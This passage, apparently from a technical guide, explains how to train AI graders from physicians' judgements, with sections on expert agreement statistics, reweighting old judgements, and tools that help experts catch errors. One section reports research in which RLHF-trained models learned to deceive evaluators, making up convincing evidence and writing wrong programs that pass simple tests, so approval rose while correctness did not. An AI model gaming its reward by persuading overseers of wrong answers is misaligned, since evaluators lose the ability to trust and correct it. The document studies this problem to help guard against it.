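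Restarting has a drawback too, because the final policy can improve only as much as one round of training allows. The earlier policies are used only to produce answers for the expert to judge. But repeating a training run takes no physician time, so restarting will often be worthwhile when experts are scarce.

### Why fresh judgements help

Ye and Benton's retraining experiment, which also used a stronger AI model as the expert, shows more directly what a grader gains from later rounds. New policies trained from the original model recovered the whole gap when the grader came from round two or three, but not when it came from round one.

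At the start of training, all three graders agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred steps, the graders from later rounds had a consistently higher advantage correlation. This gap appeared only once training had changed the stories, which suggests that fresh critiques help because they cover outputs that optimisation produces. If the extra critiques had simply taught these graders more about short stories in general, they should have done better from the start.

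The later graders had also learned from more critiques in total, so this experiment alone doesn't separate the effect of the critiques' source from the effect of their number. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the round-one grader and the round-four grader that used only the latest batch each learned from 1,000 judgements, and both trained policies that started from the original model. The round-four grader learned from judgements of an optimised policy's answers, and it avoided the collapse at large distances. This configuration had only four seeds, but Bai and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized datasets also favoured including answers from improved policies.

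A test on the original policy's answers would have missed the difference between Ye and Benton's graders, so a developer should also test new graders on expert-scored answers from later in training. In the version of their loop that rewrites the grader's instructions, Ye and Benton reused the outputs the expert had scored when checking for over-optimisation, adding them to the pool for choosing the next instructions.

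### Reweighting old judgements

Ackermann and colleagues' four-step method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, reweights old judgements to suit the current policy and needs no new ones.

1. The original policy writes pairs of answers, and the expert picks the better one in each pair.
2. The grader trains on these choices with equal weights, and the policy trains against the grader.
3. For each old pair, the developer calculates how much more likely the two answers have become:

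$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a_1\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(a_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(a_1\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{orig}}(a_2\mid x)}$$

4. The developer retrains the grader with these weights, makes the current policy the new reference for the distance penalty, and continues training. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

Here $\pi_{\text{orig}}$ and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ are the probabilities that the original and current policies give to answers $a_1$ and $a_2$. If both answers have become twice as likely, the pair gets a weight of 4. With enough data, a grader trained with these weights approaches the best available grader for the current policy.

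The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter reward model, standing in for the expert, preferred the policy's answers to the reference answers. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Three rounds with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
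| Chat, Pythia, 1 billion | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains were large on summaries and modest on chat. With the 1-billion-parameter policy on summaries, the win rate rose from 71.7% after three rounds to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, so the improvement levelled off here too. Three rounds took 19% more computing time than ordinary training.

These gains may owe much to the moved reference rather than the reweighting, since Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights almost completely.

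Without flattening, a few very large weights can dominate training and make the grader unreliable. The theoretical limit on the grader's error contains a term proportional to $W/\sqrt{N}$, where $W$ is the largest weight and $N$ is the number of judgements. If $W$ doubles, keeping this term constant takes four times as many judgements. The experiments used 278,496 labelled pairs, which would take a physician over 46,000 hours to label at ten minutes each. Smaller datasets still gave some improvement.

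The developer could also combine the two approaches by collecting new critiques in each round and reweighting the older ones. The weights depend on the probability of each answer under the policy that wrote it, so the developer would have to save those probabilities or the policies themselves.

But reweighting can't supply judgements on kinds of answer that no expert has seen. The formula always works in theory, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, but a real dataset can miss rare answers. Suppose the original policy recommends ibuprofen with a particular false reassurance once in ten million answers, and training has made this common because the grader overrates it. A dataset of 278,496 pairs has about a 5% chance of containing at least one such answer. If it contains none, no choice of weights can add a physician's judgement of it.

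## When physicians can judge an answer reliably

If two physicians score the same answer 40 and 80, a grader that learns from one will contradict the other, and more rounds of critiques won't settle who is right. The loop therefore depends on how much physicians agree, which varies with the task, the case and how researchers measure agreement.

Published studies use different measures to compare language models with clinicians. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in which language models judged medical outputs. These studies used agreement rates, several versions of kappa, correlations and classification scores. Two of these measures can rank the same tasks in opposite orders.

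### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of answers to which two raters give the same grade. If two physicians each mark the same 100 answers safe or dangerous and agree on 90, their raw agreement is 90%. Raw agreement can be high simply because one grade is very common.

| | Each calls half of them dangerous | Each calls a tenth of them dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both say dangerous | 45 | 5 |
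| Both say safe | 45 | 85 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement two raters would reach if they assigned grades at random, each in their usual proportions. In the last column, two physicians who each called a random tenth of the answers dangerous, without reading any, would agree 82% of the time, so the actual agreement of 90% is only modestly better than chance.

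The same thing happens with real answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged five language models' answers to 200 questions from a German medical students' flashcard collection. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of verdicts about the smallest Gemma model and 82.9% of those about a larger one, yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.62) than for the larger one (0.66). Only about 14% of the small model's answers were correct, so physicians who marked most of them wrong would often agree by chance.

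Some researchers regard this drop in kappa as a defect and use a version that treats all grades as equally likely by chance. With two grades, this version equals $2p_o - 1$, which gives 0.80 in both columns of the table. The ordinary kappa is more useful for anchoring a grader because it reflects disagreement about the dangerous answers, which the grader most needs to get right. In the last column, 15 answers were called dangerous by at least one physician, and the physicians agreed on only 5 of them.

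### Five medical tasks

Physicians often score answers on a scale, where a near miss is better than a wide one. A weighted kappa takes this into account:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average squared difference between two physicians' scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is what that average would be if their scores were independent. If both physicians' scores have the same mean and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, then $D_e = 2\sigma^2$, and the typical (root-mean-square) difference between their scores is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\kappa_w)}$.

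Buckley and colleagues report both measures for GRAND-ROUNDS, the collection of physician scores they used to train PrecepTron. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their kappas.

| Task | Scale | Difference that still counts as agreement | Raw agreement | Weighted kappa | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management cases | points for each question, added up per case | 10% of the maximum | 95% | 0.90 | 0.45σ |
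| *NEJM* case conferences | 0–5, for closeness to the correct diagnosis | 1 point | 92% | 0.68 | 0.80σ |
| Emergency department cases | same 0–5 scale | 1 point | 88% | 0.66 | 0.82σ |
| Consultation notes (*NEJM* Healer) | 10 points in four parts | 1 point | 77% | 0.83 | 0.58σ |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases | 19 points for reasoning, diagnosis and next steps | 1.9 points | 67% | 0.92 | 0.40σ |

The landmark cases have the lowest raw agreement and the highest kappa. On a 19-point scale, two physicians can easily score an answer two points apart, which counts as a disagreement. But scores varied much more than that from answer to answer, so the physicians still ranked the answers in nearly the same order. On the case conferences, most scores were near the top of a short scale, where two physicians can score within a point of each other without agreeing on which answers are better.

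Buckley and colleagues summed the scores for each management case before checking agreement, so a generous mark on one question could cancel a harsh mark on another. This accounts for part of the 95% agreement. The kappa of 0.90 was calculated from the separate questions, so it is better evidence that physicians agreed.

Even a high kappa may overstate the agreement that matters for training, because these kappas cover answers to many different questions, while training depends on agreement about answers to the same prompt. Suppose the quality of answers has a variance of 60 between prompts and 40 within them, and each physician's scores add an error with a variance of 50. Two physicians' scores then correlate at 100/150, or 0.67, over all answers, but at 40/90, or 0.44, over answers to a single prompt. Similarly, Goel and colleagues' experts mostly preferred the trained model but often disagreed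 about individual research goals. Before relying on physicians' agreement, a developer should therefore have two of them score several answers to each prompt.

### A known answer

Scoring should be easier when the physician knows the correct diagnosis. The 0–5 scale for case conferences and emergency cases measures how close an answer is to that diagnosis. Philipp and colleagues showed their physicians a reference answer next to the answers they had to judge.

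Even with the reference answer, pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of verdicts, averaged over the five models, with a kappa of 0.61. The instructions told them to reject answers that were too vague or left out something necessary, and a reference answer doesn't settle whether a differently worded answer is complete enough. These figures don't show how much disagreement the reference removed, because no comparison group judged the same answers without it.

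### Enough information about the patient

Suppose someone asks about ibuprofen for a sore knee but doesn't mention that they take warfarin. One answer recommends a modest dose and adds, "check with a pharmacist if you take other medicines." One physician might accept this as a sensible precaution, while another might want a question about other medicines before any recommendation.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed information from HealthBench conversations by deleting the second half of the user's last message. Four language models replied to the shortened conversations. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the replies on whether they dealt appropriately with the missing information, by acknowledging it, expressing uncertainty or asking a question. The clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 (74%, kappa 0.47). One approved 26 replies and the other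 approved 35.

The clinicians did not rate any replies to the complete conversations, so the kappa of 0.47 cannot show whether missing information makes physicians disagree. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.24 to 0.68. Some of the disagreement may also come from the deletions. Afrasyab checked the 33 different prompts behind the 50 replies and judged that 14 were still answerable. Seven were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where expressing uncertainty was not very relevant.

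A sensible precaution for the loop is to decide in advance what a good answer should do when information is missing. If the instructions require a question about other medicines before any recommendation of ibuprofen, the two physicians don't have to work out a standard themselves.

### Whole answers or single sentences

Physicians' agreement also depends on whether they judge a whole answer or its individual sentences. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate 300 answers to patients' questions. Physicians had written a third of the answers, and two language models had written the rest. Three physicians rated each answer in two ways. In the coarse design they rated the answer as a whole, and in the fine design they rated up to six of its sentences separately. Both designs used five grades, from "disagree" to "agree". The researchers later merged these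 into three because the extra grades added variation but no useful information.

| Agreement between physicians (Randolph's kappa) | Whole answers | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

A physician can check a factual claim one sentence at a time, but relevance depends on how the sentences fit together. It is uncertain whether rating sentence by sentence improves agreement on how well an answer communicates risks. When the researchers instead counted an answer as adequate if at least one sentence mentioned a risk, kappa was 0.27, barely higher than for whole answers.

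The 0.90 for correctness is less impressive than it looks because nearly all the sentences were correct, with average correctness above 0.9 out of 1 for all three sources of answers. Two physicians who approved every sentence without reading it would have agreed perfectly. Randolph's kappa doesn't adjust for this because it assumes that all grades are equally likely by chance.

Rating answers sentence by sentence may still have made the judgements fairer. When rated as a whole, physician-written answers scored 0.78 for correctness, while the language models' longer answers scored over 0.9. When physicians rated each sentence separately, the physician-written answers scored 0.99. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters had confused length with correctness. A grader trained on whole-answer scores could learn the same preference for longer answers.

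Physicians took four minutes on average to rate a whole answer and nearly eight to rate its sentences. Four minutes is well below the ten assumed for a critique, but these answers were only a paragraph or two long, and the physicians filled in scales instead of explaining their reasons. Rating three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the results closely matched ratings of all six. Rating only three is a good way to estimate average correctness, but it could miss the one sentence that recommends ibuprofen.

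### Seniority, specialty and explicit answers

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the judgements of junior and senior physicians in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark similar in design to HealthBench. The junior group had 90 members, 80 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training). The senior group had 45, all fully trained. Each group marked answers from 11 language models to 250 cases against 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, making 82,500 decisions.

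Zheng and colleagues measured agreement between the groups by macro-F1, the 0-to-1 score that HealthBench also used. It averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the model that wrote the answers. Each group marked about half of the criteria as met (51% and 54%), so an average of 0.77 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 77% and a Cohen's kappa of about 0.54.

Neither group was much stricter than the other overall. But two residents might also disagree on 23% of the criteria, so this comparison alone doesn't show that seniority affects judgement. A developer could test this by having pairs of residents, pairs of senior physicians and mixed pairs mark the same answers. If mixed pairs agreed as often as the others, residents, who are cheaper, would be adequate for this kind of work.

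Physician agreement depended more clearly on the answers themselves. Agreement was poor (below 0.6) on about 28% of cases for the two models with the lowest average, compared with 5–7% for the three with the highest. The contested answers were often broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a medicine. For example, if an answer tells someone on warfarin to "be careful with painkillers", one physician might accept that as a warning about bleeding and another might not. Graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs also commonly counted implied content as stated, which was treated as an error, but physicians might have disagreed on some of those cases too.

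Physicians may lack the expertise to judge answers outside their specialty. Eight of Philipp and colleagues' ten physicians work in neurology departments, but the questions covered the whole medical curriculum. The physicians could decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise, and the median physician did so 2.7% of the time on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Without that option, they would have had to guess, and their guesses would have looked like ordinary verdicts in the training data. Language models given the same option rarely used it, and seven of nine declined on no more than 0.51% of answers.

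### The reference changes a grader's score

When physicians disagree, how good a grader appears depends on whose verdicts it is compared with. Afrasyab had four language models judge the same 50 replies that the clinicians had judged.

| Model as judge | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
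| Grok 4.3 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Gemini ranked second when measured against the first clinician and last against the other. With only 50 replies, the confidence intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but a developer who had hired one clinician would have seen one set of results and might have chosen a grader from it.

A grader scores much higher if it only has to match at least one expert than if it has to match the majority. Suppose three physicians give yes-or-no verdicts and disagree on 40% of answers. A coin toss would match at least one physician on all of those answers and on half of the rest, or 40% + 60% × ½ = 70% overall, but it would match the majority on only 50%. A claim that a grader agrees with experts therefore means little unless readers know which experts and how the researchers combined their verdicts.

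A grader also agrees more with a majority of physicians than with a single physician, because a majority is less erratic. In Philipp and colleagues' data, the average kappa was 0.61 between two physicians and 0.71 between one physician and the majority of the other nine. The best language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the majority of all ten. The model therefore did about as well as a physician by the fairer comparison, which is with 0.71, and comparing it with 0.61 would misleadingly suggest that it did better.

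### The highest correlation a grader can reach

Even a perfect grader wouldn't correlate perfectly with an inconsistent physician. Let a physician's score be

$$X = T + E$$

where $T$ is the score that a very large panel of similar physicians would give on average, and $E$ is an independent error with an average of zero. The reliability of a single physician is the share of the variance that comes from $T$:

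$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Reliability is also the correlation between two physicians' scores, because $T$ is all that those scores have in common. Now suppose that a grader's scores equal $T$ exactly. Their covariance with $X$ is $\sigma_T^2$, so their correlation with it is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

If the reliability is 0.5, the perfect grader correlates with a single physician at only 0.71. Averaging the scores of $k$ physicians divides the variance of the error by $k$, which raises the reliability to

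$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Averaging three physicians' scores raises a reliability of 0.5 to 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the highest possible correlation to 0.87. The table gives the reliability of the average score, with the highest possible correlation in brackets.

| Physicians per answer | Single-physician reliability 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (0.55) | 0.50 (0.71) | 0.70 (0.84) |
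| 3 | 0.56 (0.75) | 0.75 (0.87) | 0.88 (0.94) |
| 5 | 0.68 (0.83) | 0.83 (0.91) | 0.92 (0.96) |
| 10 | 0.81 (0.90) | 0.91 (0.95) | 0.96 (0.98) |

The ten-physician panel provides a rough check on the 0.61 figure. If 0.61 is the reliability of one physician, nine physicians together have a reliability of 0.93, and one physician should correlate with the other nine at $\sqrt{0.61 \times 0.93}$, or about 0.76. The actual kappa was 0.71. A slightly lower result isn't surprising, because the formula assumes that scores are averaged instead of decided by majority vote, and that physicians' errors are independent and equally large.

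A grader can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other, although Buckley and colleagues describe the agreement between physicians as an upper limit. In the formula, both physicians' errors lower their agreement with each other, but only one physician's error lowers a perfect grader's agreement with that physician. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter grader on physicians' decisions. Its macro-F1 was 0.84 with the junior group and 0.81 with the senior group, compared with 0.77 between the two groups. Random errors in the training data partly cancel as the grader learns from thousands of decisions, so it can be more consistent than the physicians who made them.

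The ceiling also matters when a developer checks a grader during training. With the within-prompt reliability of 0.44 from the earlier example, no grader could have an advantage correlation above 0.67 with a single physician. A measured correlation of 0.5 would mean a correlation of 0.75 (0.5/0.67) with the panel's average view. A developer who didn't know the reliability might stop training to repair a grader that was working reasonably well.

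### Three opinions on one answer, or one opinion on three

Collecting more opinions on each answer makes its score more reliable but means fewer answers get scored. The better choice depends on what the developer wants to learn.

As with the stand-in expert's scores, one opinion per answer is better for measuring the policy's average, provided that the errors are independent. With $n$ answers and $k$ opinions on each, the squared standard error of the average is

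$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{nk}$$

When the total number of opinions, $nk$, is fixed, only the first term changes, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.58 points when one physician scores each of 300 answers, compared with 0.82 when three physicians score each of 100 answers.

Similar reasoning applies to training a grader. Three noisy scores on three different answers carry about as much information about the physicians' standards as three scores on one answer, and they also expose the grader to more kinds of answer. The extra variety should help, since over-optimisation often comes from answers unlike those in the training data. This argument is statistical, though, and a few bad scores might do more harm when the training set is very small or heavily repeated.

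Asking several physicians is worthwhile when a single verdict matters, as it does for a test set that the developer will use for every grader, an answer that may be dangerous, or a rubric criterion that will affect thousands of scores. If each physician is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict of three physicians is right 94% of the time.

With yes-or-no verdicts, a third physician is needed only when the first two don't agree, because a third vote can't change the majority when they do. Philipp and colleagues used a version of this design for a further 3,600 questions. After two physicians had judged the answers, 2,770 of the 18,000 answers (15%) had no majority verdict, and a third physician settled 92% of those. If the third physician reads only the answers without a majority, this design takes about 2.15 opinions per answer instead of 3.

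Choosing the contested answers in advance would be harder. Philipp and colleagues also asked their physicians to rate each question as easy, medium or hard, and the physicians' agreement was only 0.21 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. A single physician's rating of a question as easy is therefore a poor reason to skip the second opinion.

A reasonable plan is to collect one opinion on most answers and two on a random subset, so the developer can estimate how reliable the opinions are. The subset shouldn't be too small. If the true correlation between the two scores is 0.5, scoring 100 answers twice lets the developer estimate it to within about 0.15 in 95% of cases.

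The same physician should also judge all the answers to a given prompt. Suppose a generous physician scores everything 12 points too high and a strict one scores everything 10 points too low. If the generous physician scores an answer worth 60 and the strict one scores an answer worth 65, the answers get 72 and 55, and the worse one ranks higher. If either physician scores both answers, the better one leads by 5 points.

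### Noise and real disagreement

Averaging physicians' scores works well when they differ because of slips, haste or a vague scale, but badly when they hold different views. Suppose half of a panel thinks that any answer about painkillers and warfarin must send the patient to a pharmacist first, and half thinks that direct advice is better. An answer that gives direct advice might get 50 from the first half and 90 from the second. Its average of 70 represents nobody's opinion and is the same as that of a mediocre answer that everybody scores at 70. Adding more physicians makes the average more precise but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

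One way to distinguish inconsistency from a difference in standards is to have the same physician rate the same answer again. A physician who changes the verdict is inconsistent, while one who repeats it but disagrees with colleagues probably has a different standard. Bologna and colleagues had each of their six physicians repeat six ratings at the end of the study. The table compares this self-agreement with the agreement between physicians, converted from kappa to raw agreement on the three-grade scale.

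| Whole answers | Same physician, second time | Two different physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 83% |
| Relevant | 86% | 81% |
| Communicates risks | 47% | 49% |

On correctness, the physicians were more consistent with themselves than with one another, which suggests they had stable but different standards. On risks, a physician's earlier rating predicted the later one no better than a colleague's rating did. These figures are rough because each row has only 36 repeated ratings. The paper also describes the risk ratings in one place as having two grades, which would make the last figure 62%. But a self-agreement of 47% on whether an answer communicates risks is worrying for the warfarin question, where the risk is the most important part of the answer.

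Bologna and colleagues think that risks are hard to rate because the physician has to imagine what the answer should have included, and they suggest trying risk checklists. A criterion such as "warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding" gives the physician something specific to check for in the text. The person who writes the checklist makes the difficult judgement instead, and only has to make it once per question.

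Afrasyab's two clinicians disagreed on 13 replies, and their approval totals imply that the same clinician was more lenient on 11 of them. If each were equally likely to be the more lenient one, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. That figure treats the replies as independent, although some shared a prompt. The clinicians probably had different thresholds for how much uncertainty an answer should express. Averaging their verdicts would produce a compromise threshold that neither had chosen.

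Scores of 50 and 90 show that two physicians disagree, but written critiques can also show whether they apply different standards or one of them missed something. If one physician objects that an answer should have mentioned a pharmacist and another replies that this was unnecessary, the developer can decide which standard to use and add it to the rubric. If one physician overlooked the word "warfarin", a second reading is enough.

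Sometimes both views are legitimate, as when specialists and general practitioners apply different standards, or when practice differs between countries. Buckley and colleagues suggest training a separate grader for each panel and comparing the results. This keeps the disagreement visible, but each grader has fewer judgements to learn from, and the developer still has to choose which grader to use to train the policy. None of these methods can detect an error that misleads all the physicians in the same way, because they would agree on the wrong verdict.

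## Outputs that experts misjudge, and aids to their judgement

A mistake that all the physicians share becomes more harmful in reinforcement learning, because a policy rewarded for their approval can learn to write the kind of wrong answer they accept. The same experts would then praise those answers in their critiques, and retraining the grader on those critiques would reinforce the mistake.

A rising approval rate can hide this. Let $c$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $s$ the share of correct answers that the expert approves, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that the expert approves. The overall approval rate is

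$$A = c\,s + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose 60% of the policy's answers about warfarin are safe, and a physician approves 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the dangerous ones. The approval rate is 62%. If training makes the dangerous answers more convincing, so that the physician approves half of them, approval rises to 74% without any gain in safety. Approval would also have reached 74% if the share of safe answers had risen to 77%. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to know which answers are safe.

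### Higher approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separated the two effects by using tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

For the reading task, the team trained one policy against a grader trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another against a grader trained on general chatbot preferences. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a grader, so the team instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This imitated human evaluators, who in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

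People then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions per task and earned a bonus for correct verdicts. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer, and the 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| | Reading, task-specific grader | Reading, general grader | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
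| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific grader, readers' accuracy ended up below chance. Readers tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

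The untrained model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. The trained model's arguments were consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

Asking more people would have made some of these results worse, because majority voting helps only when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If three readers each independently approve a wrong answer 41.0% of the time, a majority of them approves it about 37% of the time. If the individual rate is 65.1%, the majority approves it about 72% of the time.

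When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, and that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make wrong answers more persuasive.

Physicians might well resist persuasion better than these evaluators. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, and at an ordinary reading speed a person could read perhaps a fifth of one in three minutes. The graders also stayed fixed during training, so the experiment doesn't show what fresh critiques would have done. But it does raise the question of how far persuasion explains why machine learning experts preferred Goel and colleagues' trained model in 70% of judgements. Nobody carried out the research plans, so that preference can't show how much of the improvement was real.

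### Clinicians and confident wrong answers

Clinicians also miss errors in answers that nobody has optimised against a medical grader. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected GPT-4's long answers to 319 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They chose questions that were hard for GPT-4, so that 80% of its answers disagreed with the answer key. Clinicians, mostly doctors working in the UK, assessed the answers without seeing the key, with two clinicians per answer. They could search online, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question.

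On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. Some of these keys may be wrong or may reflect American practice, so the team left those questions out of its tests. On the remaining 222, a single clinician approved 57 of the 62 correct answers and 89 of the 160 flawed ones. A grader trained on those approvals would have learned from more flawed answers than correct ones.

These questions are much harder than a typical sample, and the clinicians would presumably have caught more errors on ordinary ones. But training also selects for answers that are hard to judge, so a test of hard cases may better resemble the answers a model gives late in training.

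Clinicians seemed to do much better on a second medical set, which contains arguments about surgical questions. The majority verdict of three clinicians caught 35 of 39 flawed sentences. However, a sentence counted as flawed only if two earlier reviewers had both objected to it, and the test excluded sentences on which they disagreed. A mistake most clinicians share would therefore have counted as correct. The exam key is imperfect, but it can contradict the participating clinicians.

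Physicians may also struggle to improve on a model's answers. For HealthBench, OpenAI asked physicians to write the best answers they could while referring to answers from several models. The physicians' answers scored higher than those of the September 2024 models, but not higher than those of the April 2025 models. The scores came from rubrics written by physicians, so by their profession's own criteria, the physicians could add little to the newer models' answers.

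Physicians can still judge a model's answer even when they can't write a more complete one. For example, a physician can recognise that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. This suggests that physicians' time is better used for finding specific errors than for writing ideal answers for a policy to imitate.

### Critiques from a model

A model could read the answer first and point out possible errors to the physician. OpenAI tested this on computer code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors produced much of the training data by inserting subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Each contractor described the bug, checked that an existing critic sometimes missed it, and rated several critiques of the altered code. Knowing about one real bug made it easier to tell a useful critique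 from one that only sounded plausible.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. The human critics had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human critics did.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more thorough critiques than people working alone, and included fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did alone. Each false claim takes up a physician's time, and a believable one could turn a correct judgement into a wrong one.

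The team also ran CriticGPT on answers that a human had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave a rating that low in only 6% of cases. This comparison overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some people may also have lowered the rating because the critique persuaded them of a nonexistent error.

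*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a weaker judge benefits from a critic. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle and defended its solution. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model agreed or disagreed with the solution and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

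The critic improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. Further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

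These explanations are tentative because there were only five pairs, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable. All the judges were models, and a computer could check every solution. Still, before giving physicians a critic, a developer could cheaply test both conditions by comparing how well the critic and the physicians detect errors, and by recording whether the physicians verify the critic's claims.

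The first comparison requires answers with known errors, which *FindTheFlaws* supplies for medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Its annotations identify the error in each flawed answer, so researchers can test whether a critic found the real error or rejected the answer for a bad reason. The table gives results for the medical exam questions. For the last column, a Claude model judged whether each explanation matched an expert's.

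| Judge | Correct answers approved | Flawed answers caught | Flawed answers with the right error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single clinician | 92% | 44% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 24% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 48% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 79% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 78% | 66% |

When Llama rejected a flawed answer, it identified the right error about 20% of the time, compared with about 85% for o3-mini. Critiques from a model like Llama would mislead a physician even when its verdict was right. The clinician's 34% may be too low, because two clinicians can describe the same fault differently or find different faults in one answer. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current critics probably do better. The questions were chosen because GPT-4 got them wrong, so they may also be harder for related models such as GPT-4o.

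### Seeing the model's verdict

People who know a model's answer tend to move towards it, even when it is wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban. They gave a first answer alone, discussed the question with a model, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and it was correct on exactly three of the four questions.

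Accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the model's answer. On average, their confidence moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Someone who started with 50% confidence in that answer would have moved to about 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. These arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, and their stated confidence was less well calibrated. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after searching online, even when the answers were wrong.

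These results also weaken an earlier reason for optimism, the finding by Bowman and colleagues that people working with a model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the advantage may have come from people using what they already knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy helps less as models improve, because there are fewer questions on which the person knows more than the model.

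Experts' expectations may also affect their judgement, though none of the participants were judging their own specialty. From question 150 of the medical exam set onwards, the team told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. The clinician who had worked on every question then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians' verdicts hardly changed. This is weak evidence because the questions also differed between the two periods, but it suggests that what a developer tells physicians about the policy can affect their verdicts.

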